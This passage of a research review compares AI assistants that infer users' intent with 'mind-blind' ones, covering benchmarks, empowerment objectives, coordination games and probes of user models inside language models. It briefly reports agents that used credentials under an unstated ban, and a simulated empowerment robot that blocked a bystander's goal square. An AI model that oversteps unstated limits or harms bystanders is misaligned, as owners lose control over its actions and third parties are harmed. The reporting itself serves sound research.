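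*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) was a larger test of five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in four harnesses, the programs that give a model its context and tools. Each of 48 tasks had a complete version and six incomplete or ambiguous ones. Agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs with complete instructions, 19.4% when background information was missing, 12.5% when the goal was missing and 0% when the constraints were missing. Without the constraints, they still finished the work in 77.5% of runs, but always broke a rule they hadn't been told about, such as a ban on using certain credentials.

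The agents seldom asked for clarification. In three of the harnesses, they did so in 8.5% to 10.7% of the runs with unclear instructions, on average, and in the fourth, NullClaw, in 26.6%. The models were the same in all four, so we may learn little about a model from how often it asks in one harness. Nobody answered the questions in this experiment, but Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers would have raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, and only from zero to 3.2% when the constraints were missing.

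Missing constraints are especially hard to catch by counting options, because an agent that sees one clear way to do the job finds nothing to ask about. A human colleague might suspect that the owner would object to using those credentials. A fixed list of actions that always need permission would help a mind-blind agent only with problems its designers had foreseen.

### Helping whatever the goal is

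Questions take up the requester's time, and some requesters haven't decided what they want. If the requester is standing in a corridor with three locked doors, a robot can help by bringing all three keys, without finding out which room they want to enter.

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, turned this idea into a general objective. Their robot tries to increase the person's empowerment, which measures how much information the person's actions carry about what happens next:

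E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s) = max [H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)]

A is a sequence of actions that the person might take in situation s, and S′ is the situation they end up in. H is uncertainty in bits, and the maximum is over all the ways of choosing among the action sequences. The first H is the uncertainty about where the person will end up, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if their actions were known. If every action has only one possible result, empowerment is log₂ of the number of situations the person can reach.

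Without a key, the requester can only stay in the corridor, so their empowerment is log₂ 1, or zero bits. With the left key they can be in either of two places, which gives one bit, and with all three keys they can be in any of four, which gives two bits. If two of the doors open into the same room, all three keys give only three places, or 1.58 bits. A trolley that carried the requester into a random room would produce varied outcomes but no empowerment, because the requester's actions would not affect where they ended up.

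The team compared this objective with goal inference in a gridworld where heavy blocks surrounded a simulated person. The robot could move the blocks but couldn't see the person's goal. These are the results over 100 trials that began with the person in the centre of the grid. The average number of steps excludes failed trials.

| Robot's method | Person reached the goal | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
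| Goal inference, two candidates including the right one | 100% | 2.57 |
| Goal inference, two candidates but not the right one | 55% | 3.30 |
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |

Goal inference worked best when the list of goals was short and correct. When it failed, the robot had put a block on top of the person's real goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the robot no further evidence, so neither made progress. A robot that maximised empowerment would have moved the block simply because it was in the way.

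Twenty people also played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags, with a software copilot that could override their controls. They landed successfully 33% of the time when the copilot's training included a bonus for a rough substitute for empowerment, and 17% without the bonus. The copilot couldn't see the flags, but both versions were rewarded for landing in the right place and could see the player's last 20 actions. Either could therefore have learned to infer the player's target, so this is not a clean test of help without goal inference. Du and colleagues also found that too large a bonus made the copilot hover, which prevented the player from landing.

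### A bound on the average reward

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) examines when greater empowerment helps people get what they want. It uses *effective* empowerment, which depends on how the person tends to act rather than on the best possible way of choosing actions. If the requester has all three keys but always stays in the corridor, their effective empowerment is zero. If they stay half the time, go left a quarter of the time and use each of the other two doors an eighth of the time, it is 1.75 bits, compared with a maximum of two.

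Their theorem can be written as

J ≥ (e ÷ β) × √E

J is the person's reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over all the goals they might have. E is effective empowerment added up over time, with later moments counting slightly less, and is measured in natural units of about 1.44 bits each. The constant e is about 2.718, and β is the measure of rationality from the softmax model. With β = 2, an empowerment of 0.04 guarantees an average reward of at least 0.27, and 0.16 guarantees at least 0.54.

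The proof concerns the distant future. A single action reveals something about where a person will be much later only because it reveals which goal they are pursuing. If the person chooses actions by softmax, their actions can reveal their goal only if some actions serve it better than others, so they must have some reward to gain. High empowerment therefore requires at least a certain amount of reward.

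The theorem assumes that the person follows the softmax model, that they can eventually reach every situation, that the robot looks far enough ahead, and that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all situations. The last assumption is the least realistic, since people are much more likely to want some situations, such as being at home, than others. The result also applies to the average over goals, so it guarantees nothing for a person with one particular goal. It also sets only a minimum, so a robot that raises the minimum may still miss an action that would have given the person more.

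Myers and colleagues tested a learning method based on effective empowerment in the cooking game Overcooked, with a simulated human partner. In a cramped kitchen, the method scored 91, compared with 39 for a method that inferred the partner's reward and 69 for a robot that moved at random. Because reward inference did so much worse than random movement, the comparison is weak evidence of how well good intent inference would do. They did not test the method with real people.

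Whether such a robot is mind-blind depends on how it estimates empowerment. The gridworld robot in *AvE* needed only a list of the moves a person could make. The later method learns which situations tend to follow from the person's present action. The definition allows this kind of behaviour prediction, but the paper describes the learned features as encoding which states the person may want to reach, so an inspector might reasonably conclude that the method includes a goal model.

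### An assistant that stops at the decision

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to a language model that suggests code as a programmer types. The assistant should supply the next few words if anyone could predict them, because typing them gives the programmer little influence over the program. It should stop where the programmer has a real choice.

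The training data comes from existing programs, in which a language model estimates how predictable each continuation is. Suppose the threshold is 0.8, and the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.4. The first three together have a probability of 0.92, but adding the fourth lowers it to 0.37. The assistant therefore learns to suggest three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer.

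Eighteen people tried this assistant and an ordinary one that could suggest up to 20 pieces of text at a time, without being told which was which. Of these, 78% preferred the empowering one. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% for the other, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. But it made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333, and they were about half as long. On these averages, each person accepted around 17 suggestions from it and 21 from the other. People seem to have preferred being interrupted less often, even though the assistant did less of the writing.

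The assistant predicts text without explicitly estimating what the programmer is trying to build. Ellis and colleagues present this as an alternative to clarifying questions, which interrupt people. But the programmer still has to make every important decision.

### Where empowerment falls short

That limits how much anyone can delegate. Bringing three keys is useful because the requester will open the door themselves. But a city that asks for a transit plan wants the AI to make thousands of choices, and each one rules out others, since money spent on a tram line can't be spent on buses. An AI that only kept the city's options open might never produce a plan, just as the copilot with too large a bonus never landed.

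Even in ordinary assistance, people often want to give up options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who decide to have a child, which reduces their choice of holidays. An assistant that maximised their empowerment might try to discourage them.

Giving one person more control can also take control from someone else. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) added a bystander to a gridworld and generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four levels of robot ability. In 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on the level, the bystander had less control with a robot that maximised its user's empowerment than with one that acted randomly. Some robots stopped on the square the bystander was trying to reach.

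Goal inference was no better for bystanders, harming them in 49% to 96% of layouts. The gap was widest when the robot could freeze the bystander for three steps, with harm in 96% of layouts under goal inference and 27% under empowerment. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring robot treated the bystander's movements as interference, while the empowering robot assumed that the bystander moved at random. Adding the bystander's empowerment to the objective largely solved the problem but significantly reduced the user's own reward.

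Finally, the person with the extra options may use them to do harm. A robot that brings all three keys to anyone in the corridor will also bring them to a burglar. A robot that infers goals might detect that something is wrong and refuse, if it has the right evidence and its designers have taught it to refuse. A mind-blind robot would need a rule that doesn't depend on the person's intentions, such as a list of who may have which key.

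## Studies that compare systems with and without intent inference

Showing previews, asking questions and providing spare items all take time or effort. A robot that estimates what the requester wants is meant to save some of it, and experiments can measure how much by giving people the same job with and without that estimate. Most of these experiments were designed to improve assistants rather than to test a ban on modelling minds, so the systems without intent inference are often weaker than one carefully designed to work without it.

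### A robot that guesses and a robot that is told

In *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2016), Liu, Hamrick and colleagues had 196 people play a browser game with virtual robots. In each round, a person and a robot had to visit five or six circles on a map as quickly as possible. Either could complete an orange circle alone, but a blue one needed both at once, so whoever arrived first had to wait. The person clicked on a circle to send their figure there.

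Everyone played with three robots. Each robot began by working out the fastest way to divide the circles. The fixed robot kept to this plan unless the person's choices made it unworkable. The reactive robot replanned each time the person reached a circle. The predictive robot could replan while the person was still on the way to one.

For half of the participants, the predictive robot inferred the person's destination from their movement. It used Bayes' rule and the softmax model, as in the example of the three keys and the step to the left. For the other half, the robot received the destination as soon as the person clicked.

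| | Fixed | Reactive | Guesses from movement | Told directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per round, compared with the reactive robot | 0.52 s slower | – | 0.47 s faster | 0.69 s faster |
| Person and robot went for the same task | 18.1% | 14.6% | 8.6% | 1.5% |
| Rating on a seven-point scale, compared with the reactive robot | 0.72 lower | – | 0.91 higher | 1.44 higher |

The robot guessed wrong about 27% of the time, and 41% of the time in the hardest layout. Guessing still saved about two thirds as much time as being told did. A wrong guess did limited harm because the robot could drop it as soon as the person's movement suggested a different goal.

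The best robot in the experiment didn't infer the person's destination, because the person's click in effect gave it that information without error. A mind-blind robot could treat the same click as a reservation, using a lookup in which clicking on the fourth circle means "this one is taken, plan for the others". The robot also assumed that the person would act optimally for the rest of the round, but this was a fixed rule for predicting behaviour, which a mind-blind robot is allowed to have. The results therefore show that early information about where its partner is going helps a robot, but not that the robot has to infer it.

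The click also added no time or work, because people had to click anyway to move their figure and the clock stopped while they chose. Someone crossing a real kitchen doesn't normally announce each destination. In a direct comparison of the two groups, the robot that was told the destination was 0.34 seconds per round faster than the one that guessed. A person completed roughly four circles per round, so a delay of more than about a tenth of a second per announcement would have cancelled that advantage. Talking while walking might not delay them at all, but it would take some attention.

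The guessing robot may not have needed a goal variable either. In this game, a person's goal is the place where they will stop next. A robot that had learned from past games how movements usually continue could have predicted that place without representing what anyone wanted. Liu and colleagues didn't include such a robot.

Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the guessing robot completed 1.7 more of the 39 one-person tasks than the robot that was told. They suggest that a wrong guess sometimes led it to do a different task, so a robot that does more of the work isn't necessarily coordinating better.

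Two features of the design limit how far the results apply elsewhere. The team chose some layouts because they expected the reactive robot to do better on them, and others because they expected the predictive robot to do better. The players also could not communicate, except through the click that only one robot could use, whereas in ordinary teamwork somebody would probably say what they were about to do.

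### When telling takes effort

*Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) analysed data from 68 people who made burgers with an AI partner in a version of Overcooked. People could send messages to their partner, but only by interrupting what they were doing. The partner ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and in half of the games it had a theory-of-mind module. Every 75 time steps, in a game of 500, this module wrote a short paragraph about the person's habits and plans, for example that they seemed to deal with the most urgent orders first. The partner took this paragraph into account when it chose what to do.

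Before testing the module with people, the team tested it with a scripted partner. The average score was 136 with the module and 115.5 without it. Each average came from ten games, and the scores varied widely. The difference is about 1.6 times its standard error, so chance could plausibly explain it, although the team considered the result conclusive.

With people, the module made no significant difference to the team's score. The experiment had four groups, and each person played three games with each version of the partner. These are the averages of their best scores:

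| Who could send messages | Without the module | With the module |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 163.8 | 165.0 |
| Only the AI | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| Only the person | 175.6 | 168.5 |
| Nobody | 177.2 | 180.8 |

People felt that the partner with the module understood them better, by about a third of a standard deviation, although nobody had told them which version was which. With the module, the partner's share of the work also rose by two percentage points.

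The effect on scores was probably small because people adapt to the AI. Participants described watching the AI, working out what it was about to do and finding something else to do, whereas a scripted partner keeps doing the same thing and leaves all the adjusting to the AI. The module may therefore have duplicated understanding that the human partners already provided.

The experiment is weak evidence of how well an explicit channel could work, because people hardly used theirs. They had to steer a chef through a hectic kitchen with the keyboard and use the mouse to pick from a clumsy menu of 11 ready-made messages, such as "We need bread". These could express what the team needed, but not who would fetch it. The vast majority of participants sent fewer than one message per game on average, and many said that messages added to their workload. The group without messages scored highest. By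 contrast, Liu and colleagues found that telling the robot was the best option when it took no effort.

### Requests that are hard to hear or incomplete

In both of those games, the players already knew what the team had to achieve, whereas a robot that receives a request has to find that out. *SIFToM* (Ying, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studied requests that were hard to understand because of background noise, an accent or a mispronounced word. If someone making a salad asked for a tomato, the robot might hear "potato".

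The system first transcribes the speech and has a language model turn it into a task. If the result is plausible enough, the robot acts on it. Otherwise, the system uses inverse planning to work out what the person is preparing, and combines this with how well each possible task fits the transcript. Suppose the transcript alone gives "potato" a probability of 0.6 and "tomato" 0.4, while the half-made salad makes a tomato four times as likely as a potato. Multiplying the two gives 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for the tomato and 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for the potato, so the tomato's final probability is 0.32/(0.32 + 0.12), or about 73%.

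Ying and colleagues used 280 requests by five people to make 3,080 recordings in a simulated household, and tested the system on them. They also filmed 36 videos of someone preparing breakfast and asking a robot for help. The table gives the share of requests for which each method identified the right task.

| | Simulated household | Breakfast videos |
|---|---|---|
| Speech only (Whisper transcription) | 0.64 | 0.50 |
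| Speech only (Gemini) | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Actions only | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Speech and inferred goal | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| People | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Using the inferred goal clearly helped. On the videos, the gain was 18 percentage points over the better speech-only system and 33 over the weaker one. Mistakes also became less harmful. In 10.2% of trials in the simulated household, the job took longer with the robot's help than without it, compared with more than 18% for every other automatic method.

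The team also ran the system on a physical robot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot, but only in a single demonstration. A person put a bowl and milk on the table and asked for the cereal box. The transcript contained "CD box" instead, but the robot still brought the cereal. The systems that relied on transcription and a language model tried to get a CD, even though their instructions included a list of possible objects and the room had no CD.

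That makes them rather poor representatives of literal interpretation. A robot that could choose only from the food in the kitchen might have matched "CD" to "cereal" by sound, without any idea of what the person was making. Matching by sound wouldn't help if there were both a tomato and a potato on the counter, but then the robot could ask, which none of the systems in the experiment could do. The intent inference depended on a complete list of possible goals, which Ying and colleagues acknowledge would make it hard to extend to more complicated settings.

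Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025), in *Theory of Mind in Action*, studied requests that are easy to hear but leave something out. Their Instruction Inference Task has 20 problems on boards adapted from the gridworld in which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS. Eight instructions are clear, six are incomplete and six are ambiguous. In one problem, the person stands beside a red door and says, "Give me a red key for this door?" Two red doors block the way to the gem they want, so a helpful assistant should bring two keys.

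GPT-4o identified the person's goal in 85% of the problems when its prompt included seven worked examples of how to reason about such requests, and in 50% when it had a plainer prompt with two sample problems. With the same two prompts, DeepSeek-R1 scored 80% and 60%, and the smaller Gemma-3-27B scored 30% and 5%. The 52 human participants, who each did ten problems, averaged 80.4%.

Both prompts called for inference, so these figures show how much the quality of inference can vary within one model, not how an assistant that infers intent compares with one that doesn't. Gemma came closest to a literal assistant. When the person said they would get the blue key and asked for a red one, it handed over a red key without accounting for what the person would do next. The scoring depended on recognising the person's goal, so an assistant could lose marks even if it did exactly what the person asked.

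The models were also poor at telling clear instructions from unclear ones. The published precision and recall imply that GPT-4o called all 20 instructions unclear when given the plainer prompt. With the worked examples, it called 17 unclear, including five of the eight clear ones. If it had asked the person a question each time, at least five of the 17 questions would have been unnecessary. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models may do better.

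### Software agents that model their user

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ToM-SWE*, built a two-agent system for programmers who work with the same agent every day and soon stop repeating their preferences. One agent writes the code, and the other reads the user's past sessions, keeps a profile of their goals, habits and preferences, and advises the first when consulted. The system updates this profile after every session, which makes it a run-time model of the requester.

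The team tested the system on 500 software problems with vague descriptions, using GPT-5 to simulate the user. With Claude Sonnet 4 writing the code, the pair of agents solved 63.4% of the problems, compared with 51.9% for the coding agent alone. A second test gave the simulated users 15 different personalities and a history of earlier sessions. In that test, the pair scored 59.7% and the coding agent alone scored 18.1%. The paper's introduction gives 57.4% and 13.5% for the same test, a gap of similar size.

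A difference of more than 40 percentage points is surprising, since automatic tests decided whether the agents had solved a problem, and such tests don't check whether the user likes the style of the code. Part of the gain may have come from better questioning. Some simulated users would answer only one question, or might refuse to answer if asked too many at once, and an agent with a profile could take this into account. If so, the user model helped the agent get answers from the user rather than replacing those answers.

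How the system used the history also mattered. With all three models tested, a coding agent that could search the raw records of past sessions did worse than the pair of coding agent and separate adviser. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, searching the records reduced the success rate from 18.7% to 14.4%. In a trial on 100 problems, a single agent that both wrote the code and modelled the user solved 27.2%. This suggests that the separate adviser contributed something beyond the information about the user. The main comparison didn't include an adviser that knew nothing about the user, which would have helped to separate the effect of having an adviser from the effect of the information.

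Zhou and colleagues also gave the system to 17 professional developers for three weeks. The developers accepted 74% of its 174 suggestions outright and another 12% after changing them. The study had no control group, so it can't show whether the system helped them work better or faster. One developer said it helped them "explicitly write out rules I already have in my previous conversations". Some of the suggestions were simple rules, such as adding tests for new functions or keeping edits small. A developer could put rules like these in a file once, and a mind-blind agent could follow them. The study didn't test how much of the benefit such a file would provide.

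*TARS* (Todisco, Della Porta and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that explains code. Users filled in a questionnaire about their expertise, role and preferred style, so the assistant didn't have to infer any of this. The 18 participants took 224 seconds on average to understand a piece of code with the assistant and 304 seconds without any AI help, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The experiment didn't test the assistant without the questionnaire, so it can't show what the questionnaire added to the explanations.

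Another approach is to predict what the user will say. Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, trained a small language model to write a draft, predict the user's reply and revise the draft if it predicted a complaint. The user sees only the final version. During training, a simulated user also replied to the discarded drafts, so the model could learn from every prediction.

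The fairest comparison in Zeng and colleagues' study is between a model trained in prediction and one that followed the same steps without that training. The trained model solved 79.6% of the mathematics problems, against 77.8% for the other, and its programs passed 51.1% of the tests, against 47.0%. It also needed 8% fewer replies from the user in coding and 17% fewer in writing. The differences in score are small compared with their standard errors, but all six comparisons between versions with and without this training favoured the trained version. Training that kept the model asking more questions lowered its scores.

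A system that predicts a user's entire replies in ordinary language would probably break the ban on modelling the user's mind, even though this counts nominally as behaviour prediction, which a mind-blind system may use. If the system predicts that the user will reply "You forgot that my boss hates long reports", the prediction contains an estimate of what the user wants, and the system acts on it.

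Improving a language model's theory of mind doesn't always improve its work. In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied four techniques that raise models' scores on standard theory-of-mind tests. With simulated users, none of the techniques made the models better at answering questions, writing code or editing documents by a statistically significant amount, though some versions of GPT-4o became better at counselling conversations. A mathematics problem normally states its goal, so understanding the person who asks it may add little.

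*Beyond expert users* (2026), a study of shopping assistants based on five language models, also reports a large advantage in being told what the user wants. All five scored highly when they received the shopper's full preferences at the start, but none did as well when it had to discover them in conversation. The shopper's past ratings helped very little. The robot that learned about the click had a similar advantage, but some shoppers in this study formed their preferences while they talked to the assistant, so they couldn't have stated them all in advance.

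### Coordinating on a known goal

Some agents work well with people without being trained on human behaviour, such as the Overcooked agent that Sarkar and colleagues trained on computer-generated conventions. This might suggest that a machine can be a good partner with little information about human minds.

Other Overcooked agents fail badly with unfamiliar partners, often because they have practised only with copies of themselves. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Dizdarevic and colleagues (2025) trained ten agents separately in each of five kitchens, each agent practising only with a copy of itself. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, the agents averaged 163 points with their own copies and 59 with each other.

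The team then started the practice games from situations that had arisen when different agents played together. Each agent still practised only with a copy of itself, so it could not learn other agents' conventions. In Counter Circuit, the average score with unfamiliar partners rose to 140, and the gap between familiar and unfamiliar partners shrank from 104 points to 44. In another kitchen, the gap shrank from 61 points to 8. Two of the kitchens had almost no gap to begin with.

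Much of the apparent failure to coordinate was therefore due to a lack of experience. An agent that had never seen a plate on a certain counter might stand in a corner or keep picking up and putting down the same onion. Practice with a wider range of situations was enough for it to do better, without a theory of its partner's intentions. However, both partners in this experiment were artificial agents, and human partners may cause other problems.

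Gessler and colleagues illustrate the point with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights a numbered lamp. Whether the number is odd or even always reveals the animal. Bob can guess the animal from this rule alone, but agents that practise together learn the particular lamps their partner tends to light. They fail when a new partner lights others because they haven't seen enough of the code to learn the rule, which still holds.

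Success at Overcooked doesn't show that a machine can discover what somebody wants. Each player is uncertain about what the other will do, but both know their shared goal before anyone moves.

Coordinating on a task is a different problem from specifying it. As an example of coordination, suppose a person and a robot have both been told to take a red key and a blue key to the front desk. The robot should take whichever key the person doesn't. If it predicts the person's choice wrongly, somebody wastes a trip, but both keys still reach the desk. As an example of task specification, suppose the person asks for "the red key" and there are three red keys. The robot can still deliver the wrong one, however well it predicts the person's movements around the room, and it can't detect the mistake from its instructions.

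The circle and burger games also mostly test coordination. They measure how much it helps to anticipate a partner, and anticipation is only part of what a requester needs from a robot.

*OvercookedV2* comes closer to task specification because, in some of its new kitchens, one player knows the recipe and the other has to learn it through signals or by watching a dish being made. Wider practice was no longer enough, and existing training methods struggled with many of these kitchens, especially when the players had to work out how to communicate during the game.

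### One figure for each method

No study found so far measures all the channels on the same tasks, so the table collects one figure for each method, including some from earlier sections. The last column shows which of the three ambiguity rates the figure comes closest to: how often several candidates remain, how often the system takes the wrong action, or how often it asks a question.

| Method | Study | Figure | Closest measure |
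|---|---|---|---|
| Literal reading of one instruction | Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | 35% of the robot's help was wrong | Wrong action |
| Intent inference from words and actions | Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | 3% of the robot's help was wrong | Wrong action |
| Intent inference from movement | Liu and colleagues | Both players went for the same task 8.6% of the time | Wrong action |
| Direct report of the next goal | Liu and colleagues | Both players went for the same task 1.5% of the time | Wrong action |
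| Intent inference from unclear speech | Ying and colleagues | The system chose the wrong task in 17% of videos | Wrong action |
| Language model's judgement of clarity | Saad and colleagues | The model called 17 of 20 instructions unclear, when 12 were | Several candidates |
| Long-term user profile | Zhou and colleagues | The agents left 36.6% of vague software problems unsolved | Wrong action, mixed with lack of skill |
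| Formal specification | Siu and colleagues | People misjudged 55% of specifications | Wrong action, indirectly |
| Demonstration | Milli and Dragan | 30% of would-be teachers didn't fit the teaching model better than the literal one | Wrong action, indirectly |
| Visible motion with human correction | Wang and colleagues | People missed 11.3% of a poor robot's mistakes | Wrong action |
| Asking for help | Ren and colleagues | The robot asked at 58% of steps | Asking |
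| Empowerment | Du and colleagues | The simulated person failed to reach the goal in 0% of trials | Wrong action |

The table's rows can't be ranked against each other. A robot that asks a question and gets an answer is also receiving a direct report. The very low error rate for direct reports leaves out the effort of telling the robot, and the high cost of asking leaves out the benefit of the answer.

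The choice of tasks also matters. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote ambiguous or incomplete instructions, Ying and colleagues added noise to speech, and Zhou and colleagues made software problems vague. A system that infers intent has far more opportunity to help in these tests than it would with a typical mix of requests.

Intent inference was often compared with weak alternatives. One was a system that tried to fetch a CD from a kitchen that had none, and another was a person working without an assistant. None of the comparisons in this section included a system that followed instructions literally but had sensible defaults, a preview of its choice and users who had learned its rules.

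Most of the experiments also restricted what people could say. CLIPS's gridworld players gave one instruction, the people visiting circles gave none, and the burger cooks could only choose from 11 ready-made messages. A mind-blind system depends on people being able to say more when a request is unclear, so these limits remove its main advantage. The limits may be realistic for someone busy with another task, but not for an engineer who has an afternoon to write a specification.

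Studies with simulated users can favour systems that ask questions, because simulated users may be more cooperative than real ones. A fairer experiment would have the same people use a literal system and one that infers intent for the same jobs. They could learn how each system works and say as much as they liked, and the experiment would measure their time and effort as well as the errors.

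## Whether a language model can be kept from modelling its user

A literal assistant for such an experiment would be easy to build from a lookup table but much harder to build from a language model, the kind of system that now receives many everyday requests. Developers train these models to read intent, and the models may also learn to do it from predicting human writing.

### The developers' own instructions

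OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025, version of October 27), which describes how the company's models should behave, tells the assistant to consider "not just the literal wording of instructions, but also the underlying intent". To infer that intent, the assistant may use evidence such as the context, background knowledge and the user's history. For example, if someone pastes in an error message without comment, it should work out that they probably want an explanation. OpenAI revised the document in December 2025 and August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*, but none of the changes described there concerns reading intent.

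Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. In the announcement, it said it wants them "to apply broad principles rather than mechanically following specific rules". In the constitution, it asks Claude to take requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Anthropic uses the document to create training data and rank responses, so a developer who wanted a Claude that does not model its users would have to change what the company trains for, as well as solve the technical problem.

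Some of OpenAI's guidance would suit a mind-blind system. The assistant should assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person wants, a default that designers can set in advance. For longer jobs, the assistant and the user should agree on a scope, recorded in fields such as permitted tools, deadline and spending limit. In one example, when a user asks for a business trip to London, the assistant proposes three nights near Canary Wharf, a limit of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours before it books anything. A program could enforce the limit and the deadline without considering why the user is travelling. But the assistant had to propose them first, and it also guessed that the user would prefer a non-stop flight.

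### Finding a user model inside a network

These documents describe what developers want, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully comply. Researchers test whether a model represents its user by examining its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to predict a fact about the user from those numbers. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total, *z*, into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

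Suppose a network has two activations, and a probe for "wants the left-hand door" gives them weights of 1.5 and 0.5. If a request produces activations of 2 and −1, the weighted sum is 2.5 and the probe's probability is 0.92. This shows that the information is present, but the network might not use it. Researchers therefore change the activations along the probe's direction and see whether the behaviour changes. Subtracting twice the weights gives activations of −1 and −2, which lowers the probability to 0.08. If the robot now brings the right-hand key, the network probably uses the activations as an estimate of the requester's goal.

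*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used this method on Llama-2-Chat-13B, which has 5,120 such activations at each layer. Language models played users of different ages, genders, education levels and social classes in thousands of artificial conversations. The best probes identified these characteristics in 94% to 98% of the conversations held back for testing.

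To obtain those figures, the team added an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", after the conversation. That sentence might have prompted the model to form an estimate it would not otherwise have made. But a second set of probes, which read the activations at the end of the user's own message, still scored 91% to 96%, so the model had apparently formed an estimate without the added sentence.

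Changing the activations also changed the answers. For each characteristic, the team asked the model 30 questions twice, pushing it towards opposite descriptions of the user, such as an adolescent and an older adult. The team then used GPT-4 to match the answers to the descriptions. With the second set of probes, GPT-4 matched them correctly for 93% to 100% of the questions, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. For example, when asked about travel to Hawaii, the model first listed both direct and connecting flights. After the team shifted the activations towards low social class, it answered that there were no direct flights.

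Artificial users may fit stereotypes better than real ones. With 19 real people, the probes were right about age, gender and education 78% of the time after six turns of conversation. Averaged over all the turns, their accuracy was 58.6% for women and 70.4% for men. When the probes were wrong about a user, they sometimes still showed what the model had wrongly inferred. The model suggested dresses to one man while the dashboard showed that it took him for a woman.

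Age and class are not goals or beliefs, so a system could represent them and still be mind-blind under the definition used here. The flights to Hawaii are a harder case, because a number that makes the model leave out expensive options works partly as an estimate of what the user wants or can afford.

### Beliefs in stories

There is more direct evidence about beliefs, but it concerns fictional characters. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, gave Mistral-7B short stories such as one about Noor, a barista who fills a pitcher with oat milk. A colleague swaps the oat milk for almond milk, and Noor either sees the swap or does not. They trained probes on the model's attention heads, the components that move information between words. Probes on many heads could predict what was really in the pitcher. Probes on most heads could not predict what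 Noor believed, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers could, with more than 80% accuracy.

The team then pushed the most informative heads in the direction that stood for "the character believes this, but it is false". The table shows how often two models correctly identified the character's belief before and after this change. The last column counts only the stories that a model got right in both versions.

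| | Character sees the change | Character misses the change | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B, altered | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-7B, altered | 63% | 74% | 38% |

Random changes of the same kind had almost no effect on Mistral. Mistral's improvement in the last column suggests that the altered activations contribute to reasoning about beliefs. DeepSeek hardly improved in that column. The change seems mainly to have made it answer more often that the character was mistaken, which raised its accuracy on one version and lowered it on the other.

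Both are small models from several years ago, and a model that tracks Noor's beliefs might not track its user's. But a user who writes "I left the red key in the drawer" is telling a short story about themselves, and it would be surprising if the model's mechanism for tracking beliefs worked only on stories about other people.

Newer research aims to make models adapt more closely to their users. *UPSHIFT* (2026) describes a way to extract a person's preferences from their old conversations. The method compares the model's activations after the person's first request with those after their later corrections, and averages the differences to get a direction. If someone keeps asking for shorter answers, the direction should point towards brevity. The system adds this direction to the activations whenever that person asks something new, without retraining the model. The direction is a list of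 numbers that serves as a model of the requester at run time.

*Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) proposes letting people see and edit such models. If a user wondered why an assistant kept recommending low-sodium recipes, the paper's imagined application, Latent Mirror, would find the past conversations and internal features that seem responsible. The user could then suppress the assumption behind the recommendations. Chen and colleagues had already built a simpler version that showed the four characteristics and let people change them. One participant said that if the model's picture of her was always there, she would rather see it and be able to adjust it.

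An editor like this offers some protection against hidden manipulation, but only for features that researchers have found. It is also a poor tool for enforcing a ban. Chen and colleagues' two sets of probes read almost the same information in different ways, so erasing what one set detects might leave enough for the other to work.

### Damaging the ability

A more drastic approach is to find the weights that support theory of mind and disable them. Wu, Guo and colleagues tried this with 15 models in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (2025). They estimated how strongly each weight affected the models' answers to false-belief problems. In one problem, Sam finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the model has to complete a sentence about what Sam believes is inside. They left unchanged the weights that also mattered most for predicting ordinary text, and replaced the remaining sensitive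 weights with the average of the other weights in the same part of the network.

Changing at most 0.003% of the weights in each part of Llama-3-8B, or no more than about 240,000 of its 8 billion, lowered the model's average score on theory-of-mind problems from 61.7% to 49.0%. Changing random weights had no such effect.

The other measurements suggest that theory of mind does not occupy a tiny region that developers could cut out. The tests included control problems in which the character's belief is true, for instance because Sam learns what is in the bag. A model that had lost only the ability to attribute false beliefs should still solve these. In the table, perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

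| | Average score | Sam is mistaken about the bag | Sam learns what is in the bag | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 61.7% | 66.0% | 94.5% | 6.14 |
| Llama-3-8B, altered | 49.0% | 32.0% | 81.5% | 7.46 |
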